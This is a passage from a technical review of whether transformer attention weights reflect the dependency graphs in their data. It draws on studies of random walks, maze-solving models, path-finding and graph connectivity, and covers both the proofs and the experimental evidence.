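The graph in these results connects positions in a sequence, not states of the world. A weather record and a record of moves in a board game could have different transition matrices, but if each entry depends only on the one before, both have the same dependency graph, a line from the first position to the last. Even if first-layer attention matches this line perfectly, we can't infer from it whether rain tends to follow sun.

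*Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* separates the two kinds of structure especially clearly. A walker moves around a circle of K nodes, going clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. Because p is the same in every sequence, the model can store the transition matrix in its parameters. The model has one attention layer and no residual connection. Unlike a standard transformer, it predicts from an extra, empty position at the end of the sequence, so it needs attention to retrieve the walker's current location.

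The paper proves that, when p is strictly between 0 and 1 and the history is long enough, attention learns to put almost all its weight on the current location. The remaining weight shrinks exponentially with the length of the history. Under the same conditions, the value matrix, which here acts as the value-output map, converges to the transition matrix up to transposition and scale. For a walker at node 3, attention retrieves "node 3", and the value matrix turns this into probabilities for nodes 2 and 4.

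The experiments are consistent with this account. With six nodes, 96 observed locations and p = 0.5, the value matrix resembled the transition matrix after 50 training steps, and attention was close to 1 on the current location. Accuracy was close to 50%, the best possible for a fair walk. The circle's edges are in the value matrix and not in the attention weights. The attention weights would look the same at p = 0.7, even though the dynamics are different. In *ALPINE*'s path-finding models, the edges are also stored outside the attention weights.

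### When training fails to find the parent

The random-walk model fails when p is 0 or 1, even though the walker then always moves in the same direction and its next location is certain. The paper proves that, if all parameters start at zero and the history consists of complete laps of the circle, the model never does better than guessing, for any learning rate and any loss function of the kind the paper considers. Attention stays uniform over the history. In the six-node experiment, accuracy stayed near 1/6.

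Uniform attention gives the model the average of all the locations in the history. After complete laps, each node has appeared equally often, so this average is the same wherever the walker is now. The value matrix can't learn anything useful from it, and while the value matrix is uninformative, training doesn't push attention toward any particular position. A random walk visits nodes unevenly, so its average contains information from which the value matrix can start to learn.

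Small random starting values help only partly. With them, the fair walk approached its best accuracy after about 400 steps, but the deterministic walk still had not reached 100% after 1,000.

The same explanation predicted the results of two small language tasks. In one, the model read a list of five fruits and had to name the more frequent one, which it could work out from the average of the words. It approached perfect accuracy within 100 steps. In the other, it had to distinguish "I prefer an apple to an orange" from the same sentence with the fruits swapped. Both versions contain the same words and so have the same average, and accuracy stayed around 50% over those 100 steps.

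A flat row of attention is therefore weak evidence that the data have no dependencies. In the deterministic walk, the next location depends completely on the current one, but the attention weights don't show this dependence.

### Dependencies that change between sequences

A graph stored in fixed position scores is of little use if dependencies change with the context, as they do in language. Several later papers study transformers that must infer the graph from the prompt.

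D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, keep the transition matrix fixed but change the lag. In one sequence each token might depend on the token just before it, and in another on the token three steps back. The model has to identify the lag and then copy the right token. The paper gives a solution with three attention layers:

- The first layer compares the candidate parents of each token. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to the probability that it would lead to the token that actually appeared.
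- The second layer collects these comparisons from the whole sequence, using heads that attend to positions at regular intervals.
- The third layer adds up the evidence for each lag and attends to the token at the most likely one. The output layer then applies the transition matrix to that token.

In this model, first-layer attention weights do depend on transition probabilities between states. In the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.1, suppose the current token is A and the previous three tokens, most recent first, are A, B and A. The probabilities of reaching the current A from them are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the attention weights 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. The weights describe how the process could have reached its current state, not where it will go next.

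Trained three-layer models, including standard ones with ordinary embeddings, performed as well as this constructed solution, while two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task. For lags of 3, 5 and 7, the trained attention maps in the first and third layers were almost identical to the constructed ones. The second layer differed somewhat, probably because there are many equally good ways to collect the evidence. When D'Angelo and colleagues allowed only one head per layer, some trained models did better than the constructed solution, so gradient descent had found a more efficient method, which they could not easily interpret.

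Here, whether attention matches the dependency graph depends on the layer. The third layer matches it, the first shows transition probabilities for several possible graphs at once, and the second follows a fixed pattern that is the same for any lag. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which recovers causal structure with gradient-based scores, likewise found that raw attention was far more accurate in one-layer models than in deep ones.

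Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, let the whole graph vary. Each prompt contains several example sequences with the same hidden graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. Each position's parent is a random earlier position, and the transition matrix is fixed across the dataset. The paper constructs a two-layer model in which first-layer heads gather the tokens that appeared at the same position in each example. The second layer scores each possible parent by

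Σₗ log π(token at i in example l | token at j in example l)

After the softmax, the attention weight on j equals the Bayesian probability that j is the parent of i, given the examples.

Suppose position 3 depends on either position 1 or position 2, again with the two-state chain. In three examples, its token matched position 1's every time and position 2's twice. The odds are 0.9³ to 0.9² × 0.1, or 9 to 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The weight of 0.1 means that there is still a 10% chance that position 2 is the parent, not that position 2 has a small influence on position 3. As the number of examples grows, the true parent's weight tends to 1 even if the dependence is weak, so the weight does not measure the strength of the dependence.

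Trained models came close to this Bayesian solution but did not reach it. Wei and colleagues also compared the learned score matrix with the logarithm of the transition matrix. The average error was 0.35 after a softmax over rows but only 0.03 after a softmax over columns. The column comparison is appropriate because adding a constant to any column changes the scores of all possible parents equally and leaves the attention weights the same. A researcher who made only the row comparison would have missed the transition matrix in the parameters.

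The construction does not carry over exactly to continuous systems. Wei and colleagues tested vectors that evolve by a rotation or reflection, some shrinkage and random noise. The correct Bayesian score includes the squared length of each possible parent, but their attention layer can only multiply pairs of vectors, so no choice of parameters reproduces the score exactly. The trained model did about as well as the Bayesian method when it had close to 20 examples, but noticeably worse when it had only a few.

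In another variation, each token depends on several earlier positions to different degrees, and the model must infer how much each one matters. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that can keep a set of weights positive and summing to one. Models trained from scratch had attention patterns and predictions similar to those of the constructed model, and deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

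### Learning one dependency at a time

Models with several heads may not learn all the dependencies at once. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences where each token depends on the previous 12. These positions form three groups of four, and closer groups influence the next token more.

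Attention was uniform at first. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later phase cooperative.

In this setup, a partly trained model gives more attention to near positions than to far ones because the near groups help more with prediction, not because it has a built-in preference for recent tokens. The same phases appeared when the order of importance was reversed. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one of them first and then the other two together.

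The paper explains these phases with a simplified regression problem. If the heads start almost identical, they receive almost the same gradients and move together towards the most important position. Each of the h heads ends up supplying 1/h of the required output. Three heads may then show the same clear attention pattern, although removing one would take away only a third of the contribution. If the heads start exactly identical, they never separate, and in the experiments such a model learned only the first pattern.

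As one head starts to move away, its value matrix begins to learn the new pattern while its attention is still mostly on the old position. This adds an unwanted term to the output, and the other heads' value matrices change to cancel it. During this period, several heads attend strongly to the same position, but parts of what they copy from it cancel out. The attention weights alone would not show this cancellation.

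The amount of training data also affects which dependencies appear in the attention weights. With smaller datasets, the models went through fewer stages before their validation loss stopped improving. A model trained on 600 samples attended mainly to the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, even after it began to overfit. The third group influenced every token in the data, but a graph based on that model's attention would omit it.

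## Attention to neighbouring nodes when the graph is in the prompt

When each prompt lists the edges of a new graph, the network has to identify neighbouring nodes from the tokens. Fixed attention scores between positions are not enough, because the edge between two nodes may come first in one list and last in the next. Small transformers trained on mazes show how attention can find the neighbours.

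### Mazes as text

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained models on mazes written as text. Each cell of a square grid has its own token, such as (1,2). An open passage is four tokens: a cell, a two-way arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The prompt lists the passages in random order and then gives the start and the target, and the model writes the path one cell at a time.

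The cells of each maze are the nodes of an undirected graph, and the passages are its edges. Two cells can be side by side on the grid with a wall between them, and these pairs help distinguish attention that follows the passages from attention that follows the grid. The grid is the same in every maze, so the parameters can encode it, and over short distances the learned vectors for two cells did reflect how far apart the cells were. The passages differ between mazes, so a head can follow them only by using the prompt.

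### Adjacency heads

The smaller of the two models that Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied has six layers and about 1.2 million parameters. It was trained only on mazes without forks, where each cell has at most two open passages. The researchers first looked for heads that make the model more likely to predict the correct next cell. For each head, they subtracted the average vector for all other tokens from the correct token's vector and computed the dot product of the result with the head's output. A large positive value means that the head adds directly to the correct token's score.

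One of these heads, in the last layer, put most of its attention on cells exactly one step away through the maze in measurements from 200 examples, and they called it an adjacency head. It also put some attention on cells at larger odd distances, which are grid neighbours on the other side of a wall. (Any route between side-by-side cells has an odd number of steps, because each step moves between black and white squares if the grid is coloured like a chessboard.) The head's attention therefore mostly reflects the maze's passages, but it also slightly reflects which cells are side by side on the grid.

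This supports the claim that attention favours neighbours, although it doesn't quite isolate valid next moves. A cell in the middle of a path has one neighbour ahead and one behind, both at distance one. The one behind is also the previous token, so a head that attended only to the previous token would also score well. But such a head wouldn't attend across walls, so recency can't explain the whole pattern. The evidence is also correlational, because Ivanitskiy and colleagues left ablations to future work.

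The model often generated paths that crossed walls, even though it had an adjacency head. On unseen 6 × 6 mazes without forks, it predicted the next cell correctly 97.3% of the time when given the correct path up to a random point. When it generated whole paths by itself, only 54.3% stayed within open passages.

The larger model learned from mazes with forks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each wall from the residual stream at the single token that marks the start of the path. The probes were most accurate at layer 2 of 12, so this model had a map of the maze well before its final layers. Using the same method, they did not find a clear map in the small model, where they had found the adjacency head.

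### Connectivity heads

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, investigated how transformers build such a map. It studied two stronger models, Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt. Terry used rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens.

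In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's gather each passage at the semicolon that follows it. They do this by attending one or three tokens back, where the two cells are:

| Tokens back from the last semicolon | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | (3,4) | ↔ | (3,5) | ; | (1,2) | ↔ | (1,3) | ; |

The semicolon's residual stream then contains both ends of the passage, so later layers can read the whole edge from that one position. Beyond position 100 in the prompt, Stan's heads attend instead to the tokens five and seven positions back, which are the cells of the previous passage.

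The heads also attend to different cells. Every passage joins a cell whose row and column numbers have an even sum, such as (1,3), to one with an odd sum, such as (1,2). One of Stan's heads attends mainly to even cells and another to odd cells, so together the heads attend to both ends of a passage. The third often splits its attention between the two ends and sometimes substitutes for the odd-cell head. Spies and colleagues traced this behaviour to the queries and keys. The semicolon's query matches even cells in one head and odd cells in the others, while the position vectors probably produce the preference for tokens one and three positions back.

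These weights show where an edge appears in the prompt, but not which cells it connects. Suppose one maze has a passage between (1,2) and (1,3), and another has a passage between (4,5) and (4,4) at the same place in its list. Stan's weights at the semicolon would be about the same in both mazes, although the heads copy different cells.

The measures of successor mass described earlier would miss these heads altogether. A researcher who merges tokens into nodes and drops the rest would delete the semicolon rows, where the model gathers the edges.

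Models that read graphs may commonly merge the tokens of an edge. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) identifies "token merging" as a core mechanism in several tasks, including path-finding.

To check what the heads copy, Spies and colleagues applied each head's value-output map to the vectors for all the cells and measured the lengths of the resulting vectors. In Stan, the head that attends to even cells produced long vectors for even cells and short ones for odd cells, while the other two heads did the reverse. Each head therefore copies most strongly from the cells it tends to attend to. The pattern was much less clear in Terry, whose heads seem to specialise in even or odd cells within particular regions of the maze.

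### From copied cells to the model's moves

Spies and colleagues tested whether the model uses the two cells copied to a semicolon as an edge, since the copying alone does not prove it. They first linked the heads to an internal representation of each passage, then linked that representation to the path the model writes.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer to find the representation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set, each intended to have a single meaning. The models' behaviour did not change when they put the rewritten vectors back in, so the features had kept the information the models needed.

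Spies and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict from the features at a semicolon whether it followed a particular passage. Terry had one feature for each passage. Stan used a combination of two, one specific to the passage and one that was active for passages in general. They suspect that this happens because Stan does not fully separate the passage from its position in the prompt. This combination could also explain why earlier attempts to change a maze through linear probes failed, since pushing along a probe's single direction would also have disturbed the general feature.

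Two comparisons connect these features to the attention heads:

- For each passage, they predicted what Stan's three heads should write by passing both cells through the value-output maps and weighting them by attention. The predictions agreed closely with the autoencoder's features, but only after they subtracted 0.6 times the general feature, an amount they chose to maximise the agreement.
- Using 500 examples, they patched each head's output at the semicolon with its average from mazes without the passage. In Stan, the passage's feature responded most to the heads that handle its cells. Patching also had noticeable effects in Terry, but without a clear division of labour.

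The patching result is the stronger of the two because it measures influence in the model and involves no fitted coefficient. It also takes into account anything the first feed-forward layer does to the heads' output.

In the second stage, Spies and colleagues changed the features and checked whether the model solved the altered maze. To add a passage, they set its feature to the highest value found in a small dataset. To remove a passage, they set its feature to zero. They tried this on 200 examples for each connection and scored only the mazes that the model had solved beforehand. In one example, adding a passage between (1,2) and (1,3) made Terry write a path that used it.

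Adding passages worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. For Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. But the removal prompts listed more passages than Stan's training prompts, and Stan fails on prompts longer than those it was trained on, so the failed removals are weak evidence about its features. Any evidence of a real asymmetry therefore comes only from Terry.

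The two interventions also differed in strength. Adding a feature switched it on at every semicolon in the prompt, while removing one usually changed only the semicolon where it was already active. Removing a passage also left its two cell tokens in the prompt, so later layers might still recover it. Either difference could make removals less effective even if the model weighted presence and absence equally.

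### Tracing a path from target to source

Xu and colleagues examined where a model attends when it has to choose a route through a graph. Their graphs are stars, with k branches of m nodes each leaving a central source. The target is the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on that branch. The edges at the source don't show which branch leads to the target, so the answer depends on edges that may be far from the source.

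Their smallest model has eight layers with one head each. It makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt, so they measured where that token attends. The backtracking ratio adds up the token's attention over all layers and asks what share goes to the correct branch:

backtracking ratio = attention on edges of the correct branch / attention on all edges

Each of the k branches has the same number of edges, so uniform attention over the edges would put 1/k of its weight on the path. With four branches of three nodes, for example, 3 of the 12 edges are on the path, so chance is 0.25.

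| Branches (k) | Chance (1/k) | Branches of 3 nodes | Branches of 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Solved, ratio 0.50, no visible pattern | Failed, ratio 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Solved, ratio well above chance | Failed, ratio 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Solved, attention traces the path | Failed, ratio 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | Solved, attention traces the path | Failed, ratio 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | Failed, ratio near chance | Failed, ratio 0.10 |

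In graphs with four or five branches of three nodes, the attention maps show the last token attending to the target in the early layers and then to edges progressively closer to the source. Attention therefore follows the graph one edge at a time across layers, rather than within a single row. The ratio sums over the layers, so it can't show this order, and the evidence for backtracking also depends on the maps. Xu and colleagues conclude only that the successful models seem to rely on backtracking.

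The two-branch case suggests that attention may not reveal whether a model has understood a graph. The model solved it perfectly, but the attention ratio was exactly at chance and there was no visible pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model follows one branch at random and switches to the other if it doesn't find the target. Like uniform attention, this strategy would produce an average ratio of 0.50, since the model would follow the correct branch half the time. But the ratios for individual graphs would be near 0 or 1, whereas uniform attention would keep them near 0.5.

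The measurement also leaves out attention between the edge tokens. In the maze models, the semicolon tokens gather information about the edges before the model starts writing a path. If the two-branch model did something similar, the last token's attention might not show it.

### Pretrained language models

Training only on graphs should favour attention heads that read edges. The evidence is more mixed for pretrained language models, which learned mostly from ordinary text.

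In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to classify nodes in four real graphs. Unlike in an edge list, each node enters the prompt as one token, with a vector computed from the node's text. A typical prompt contains a central node, its eight neighbours and eight further nodes attached to each neighbour.

They expected nodes to attend most to the central node, less to its neighbours and least to the outer nodes. Instead, node-to-node attention depended mainly on position in the list, rising sharply for the last nodes, and the central node received much less than the others. Attention from the ordinary text tokens came closer to the expected pattern, peaking at the eight neighbours. However, the expected pattern is an assumption, because a model could classify a node well without every other node attending to it.

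Changing the links gives better evidence of whether the model uses them. Guan and colleagues first swapped whole groups of outer nodes between neighbours, so the prompt contained the same nodes with different links. Accuracy barely changed on WikiCS (78.6% to 78.5%) or Pubmed (83.7% to 83.6%), but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Amazon-Ratings and from 80.9% to 79.2% on Roman-Empire. When they also mixed up the neighbours and the outer nodes, accuracy on Roman-Empire fell to 62.9%. Graph neural networks, which pass information only along edges, lost accuracy steadily as the disruption increased.

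On two of the four datasets, the language model seemed to ignore which nodes were linked. Fine-tuning increased the attention from neighbours to the central node on Roman-Empire, where the model made the clearest use of the links, and reduced it on datasets where the model made little use of them.

Making attention follow the graph helped somewhat. When Guan and colleagues let each node attend only to earlier nodes within one edge, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 83.1% on Roman-Empire but fell from 82.9% to 80.5% on Pubmed. Allowing three edges on Pubmed gave 83.4%, so attending only to direct neighbours is not always best.

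Their map of attention between all the nodes averages every head in every layer, which could hide a few heads that do follow edges. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at individual heads in newer models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, with graphs written as plain lists of edges. They found heads in the middle layers whose attention maps have a sawtooth pattern, which they interpret as the model reconstructing the graph.

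Their comparison makes this hard to accept as it stands. Their reference table marks two tokens as related if their edges have the same source node, and they sorted the edges by source before giving them to the model. In the list (0,1) (0,3) (2,3), the table relates node 1 to node 3 because both appear in edges from node 0, although no edge joins them. It does not relate the two mentions of node 3, because their edges have different sources.

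Sorting also puts related tokens next to each other, so a head that favours recent tokens will partly match the table without using the graph. A head that resets its attention whenever the source changes would match it even better. That would be a sensible way to read a sorted list, but it is not the same as finding a node's neighbours. A more convincing test would keep the edges in random order and compare only pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart in the text.

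Liu and colleagues also found that the sawtooth was faint because most of these heads' attention went to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that attracts a large weight regardless of its content. Their method reduces the sink's weight and redistributes the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If the sink has 0.8 and the method halves it, the other tokens' total rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so each of their weights triples. This improved performance on graph problems and molecular prediction without retraining. The gain shows that these heads contribute something useful, but it doesn't establish that the useful part is their attention to the graph, because the method raises the weights on unrelated tokens by the same factor.

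Token order may be a more basic obstacle. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, point out that no list can keep every pair of neighbours close together. A node with 100 neighbours has at least one that is 50 or more places away, and each place may hold a whole paragraph of text. They show that rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention across such gaps. Under their assumptions, the share of the average attention score that survives a gap of δ tokens is approximately

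1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b

where b is a constant that sets the range of rotation speeds. With b = 10,000, about 69% of the score survives at a gap of 10 tokens, 44% at 100 and 19% at 1,000. These are scores before the softmax, so the percentages don't apply directly to the attention weights.

The formula assumes that the match between query and key is spread evenly over all rotation speeds. A head that relied on the slowest speeds would lose less than 1% of its score over 1,000 tokens, so training could produce heads that reach distant neighbours. However, Loveland and colleagues found that average scores on three types of random graph fell sharply as the gap grew. An ordering method designed to keep neighbours close still left large gaps. In a controlled task where the model had to combine information from several nodes, attention was weaker when the model answered incorrectly.

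They then added a bonus to the attention scores between neighbouring nodes, without retraining the model. This improved node classification by up to 18.6% on partly synthetic data and up to 5.0% on real data. Intervening on the sink also changed the results, but this intervention targets the edges specifically, so it is better evidence that the models had been giving graph neighbours too little attention.

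*Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter model with graph-based adjustments built into its attention. On a task that asks whether any path connects two nodes, many heads gave more attention to nodes in the same group and almost none to nodes outside it. This model receives the graph through its attention mechanism, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary language model would develop the same pattern from a list of edges. The groups in the illustrated graph are also cliques, in which every node has an edge to every other, so the attention map can't show whether the heads follow direct edges or connection by any path.

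## How several layers of attention reach distant nodes

The first layer of the maze models combined information about the two ends of each passage at one token. This is enough to find a node's neighbours, but following a longer path means joining edges end to end. A transformer can do this with several layers, because each layer reads vectors that the previous layers have changed.

In the four-node graph, where A reaches D through B or C, suppose the first layer writes "leads to D" into B's vector. If A attends to B in the second layer, A's vector gains information about D, which is two steps away. In the third layer, A can attend directly to D and gain information about where D leads. The weight from A to D may be close to 1, although the graph has no edge from A to D. The second-layer weight from A to B does correspond to an edge, but it brings A information about D.

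### Climbing a tree one level per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of such a circuit. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree, then names a goal leaf and the root, and the model writes the path from root to goal. The model had six layers with one attention head each and wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

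The transformer works backwards from the goal. For each edge, the first layer copies the source node to the target node's token. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, "deduction heads" find the edge that ends at the node most recently copied to the last token, and copy that edge's source there. Each of these later layers climbs one edge, so a six-layer model can climb five.

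Suppose the root is four steps above the goal. The last token is the root's token. In layer 2 it attends to the edge that ends at the goal, in layer 3 to the edge above that one, and so on up the tree. If we read the layer-2 weights as a graph, they would join the root directly to a leaf.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to find. For example, if the layer-3 head only writes the node two edges above the goal, swapping in its output from another tree with the same node there should make no difference. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two.

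The model finds many longer paths by climbing the tree from several places at once. It builds separate pieces of the path at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, then merges the overlapping pieces at the last token. Patching these tokens with activations from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. Successor mass would miss this attention, as it would miss the semicolons in the maze models.

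The heads in the last two layers have a second function. They attend to the target of every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target and raises the score of its source. The current node's successors avoid this reduction, so those with successors of their own end up with higher scores. The heads therefore help select successors even though their successor mass is close to zero, so their attention weights should not be read as showing which nodes are successors.

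All of this analysis used prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. Brinkmann and colleagues report only preliminary signs that other orders produce similar mechanisms.

### Reachable sets that grow at every node

Only one path leads up from the goal in a tree, but general directed graphs have more routes and dead ends. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used directed graphs without cycles. The models received a shuffled list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and had to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main model had six layers with one head each and no causal mask, and its graphs had up to 41 nodes.

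Accuracy depended heavily on the training graphs. Ordinary random graphs rarely require a search of more than one or two steps. A model trained on them was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. When the training graphs covered all search depths equally, accuracy was at least 96% at every depth up to 20.

Saparov and colleagues proposed that this model searches from all nodes at once. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes that it can reach. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its own set and adds that node's set to its own. The sets are computed afresh from each prompt, unlike reachability that a model memorises from training paths. On a chain in which 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and so on up to 9, the fastest version would run like this for node 1:

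| Layer | Node 1 attends to | Graph distance | Set at node 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 to 9 |

The successor mass of node 1 is 1 in the first two layers and 0 in the next two, although the model uses the same graph throughout. The search could also run in reverse, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

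To see whether a trained model does this, Saparov and colleagues traced the computation on individual prompts:

1. In the last layer, they set each of the last token's attention weights to zero, or raised it to the largest value in the row and rescaled the row. They kept the weights whose change lowered the score of the model's answer.
2. They did the same in earlier layers, looking for changes that affected either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
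3. To explain each important weight, they replaced one node label with an unused label, or deleted one position vector, and checked whether the match between query and key changed.
4. They kept only the operations that they could link into an unbroken chain from the prompt to the answer.

The first step raises weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one, through its very small weight. Brinkmann and colleagues' last two heads work in a similar way.

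The proposed algorithm accounted for 92% to 99% of the examples at each search depth, compared with at most 5% in an untrained model. But the test is fairly lenient. In the model trained on ordinary random graphs, the test detected the algorithm in 88% of examples at a depth of five, where the model's accuracy was only 26%. The test checks that information about every node on the path reaches the last token, which evidently doesn't guarantee that the model picks the right branch.

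The sets also grew more slowly than they could have. Only 69% to 86% of the merges in the successful model joined the largest sets available at their layer. Saparov and colleagues point out that the model had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double its sets every time.

The share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size approached 50 nodes, with 14 random starts for each size. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters showed no clear link between parameter count and the amount of training needed. Writing out the intermediate steps reduced the number of layers required, but the models still struggled on larger graphs. These were small models trained from scratch, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models or a different training procedure would do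 better.

### Why L layers can cover a distance of 3ᴸ

The sets in the table above at most double in each layer, but on undirected graphs attention can triple them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* for a simplified transformer that has to decide whether a path joins each pair of nodes.

Each node has one token, and its vector contains the node's row of the identity matrix and its row of the adjacency matrix. Here the adjacency matrix A also has a 1 for each node with itself, so a walk may pause. An entry of Aᵏ is therefore above zero exactly when two nodes are at most k steps apart. If h is the table of node vectors, a layer computes

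(1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where n is the number of nodes and W is a learned matrix. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero and replaces the softmax, so rows need not sum to one. Each layer appends its result to the vectors instead of adding it.

Suppose W is the identity matrix and the vectors contain Aᵐ. The scores then contain Aᵐ times its transpose, which equals A²ᵐ because A is symmetric in an undirected graph. Applying those scores to the vectors multiplies by Aᵐ again and gives A³ᵐ. Starting from A, three layers produce A³, A⁹ and A²⁷ in turn, which cover distances of 3, 9 and 27.

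If each node's vector covers everything within m steps, two nodes match when their neighbourhoods overlap, which can happen when they are 2m steps apart. Attending to the second node adds its neighbourhood, which extends another m steps, so the first node's reach can triple. In the chain example, node 1's reach could only double because it could attend only to a node already in its set.

In this construction, even the first layer's scores are I + A² rather than the adjacency matrix. On a long chain, that gives a node a score of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbour and 1 with each node two steps away. If we rescale the row to sum to one, 20% of the weight falls on the nodes two steps away. In the second layer, the scores are positive for nodes up to six steps away.

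Ye and colleagues also proved that a diameter of 3ᴸ is the limit for an L-layer model whose learned weights are non-negative. A graph's diameter is the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. For any such weights, there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the model fails, provided the graph has enough nodes. If the model never gives a positive score to unconnected nodes, each layer can join at most three paths, each no longer than the previous layer's reach, so the reach at most triples. If the model does give such a score somewhere, one can build a graph that preserves the mistake and also contains a long chain.

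Trained models matched the bound in experiments, even though their weights weren't forced to be non-negative. Two-layer models trained on 24-node random graphs were reliable up to a distance of 9, and three-layer models on 64-node graphs were reliable up to 27. A more standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers and the usual normalisation, had the same limit of 9. But it also used ReLU scores, so these results don't directly test softmax attention.

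### Matrix powers or a count of edges

A model with enough layers to reach distant nodes may still learn a different method. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On two separate chains of ten nodes each, however, the share of graphs with every pair correct fell to nearly zero, even though two layers should be sufficient because no connected pair is more than nine steps apart. The models failed in the same way on two separate cliques of ten nodes.

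To find out why, Ye and colleagues looked at the form of the learned matrix. If the weights are non-negative and each layer treats all node labels alike, they proved that W must have the form

W = S ⊗ I + T ⊗ J

where S and T are small matrices of learned numbers, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The symbol ⊗ means that each number in S multiplies a whole copy of I, and each number in T a whole copy of J. Trained models came close to this form without any constraint on their weights.

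The I part compares neighbourhoods node by node, which produces the powers of A. The J part adds up each node's entries before comparing them. In the first layer, its score for two nodes includes the product of their degrees (numbers of edges). On random graphs this is a useful shortcut, because two nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large group. But in the two cliques, each node has 10 edges, counting its link to itself, so the product is 100 for every pair, whether connected or not. Attention dominated by the J part would be high between well-connected nodes anywhere in the graph.

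The training data determine whether the model comes to rely more on matrix powers or on degree counts. Both grow early in training because both help with easy pairs. Later, disconnected graphs weaken the degree count because it wrongly links nodes in separate groups. Connected graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ strengthen it, because the matrix powers can't reach their most distant pairs and the model can reduce its loss on those pairs only by relying on degrees. If the training data contain enough of these graphs, the degree count becomes dominant.

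This suggests removing the graphs that are too large for the model from the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, nearly all of its learned matrix belonged to the I part. The more standard two-layer transformer, trained only on diameters up to 9, succeeded on the two chains. A few oversized graphs did little harm, but one-layer models trained only on graphs that were too easy, with diameters of 2 or less, did not extend the method to distance 3.

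The argument about training assumes non-negative weights of the form above, random graphs and a modified loss function. It also assumes that the model receives each node's edges in one vector. Saparov and colleagues' models had to assemble those edges from a list, so the theory may explain only part of the difficulty those models had.

### Writing the search down

A model that writes out its search can spread the steps over several passes through its layers. In trees, attention can then closely match the edges again. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that writes the path from a goal up to the root. At each step, attention puts a high weight on the current node's parent, which the model writes next.

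*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extends this kind of proof to directed graphs with branches, cycles and dead ends. The model performs depth-first search. It moves to a successor it has not visited and, when there is none, returns to the node it came from. It records every move, including the returns.

They construct a two-layer model for the task. The first layer copies information from the preceding token, so that each edge's target token contains the whole edge. The second layer has two heads:

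- The forward head finds the edges that start at the current node and adds their targets to the output. It also attends to every node in the written trace, and subtracts those nodes.
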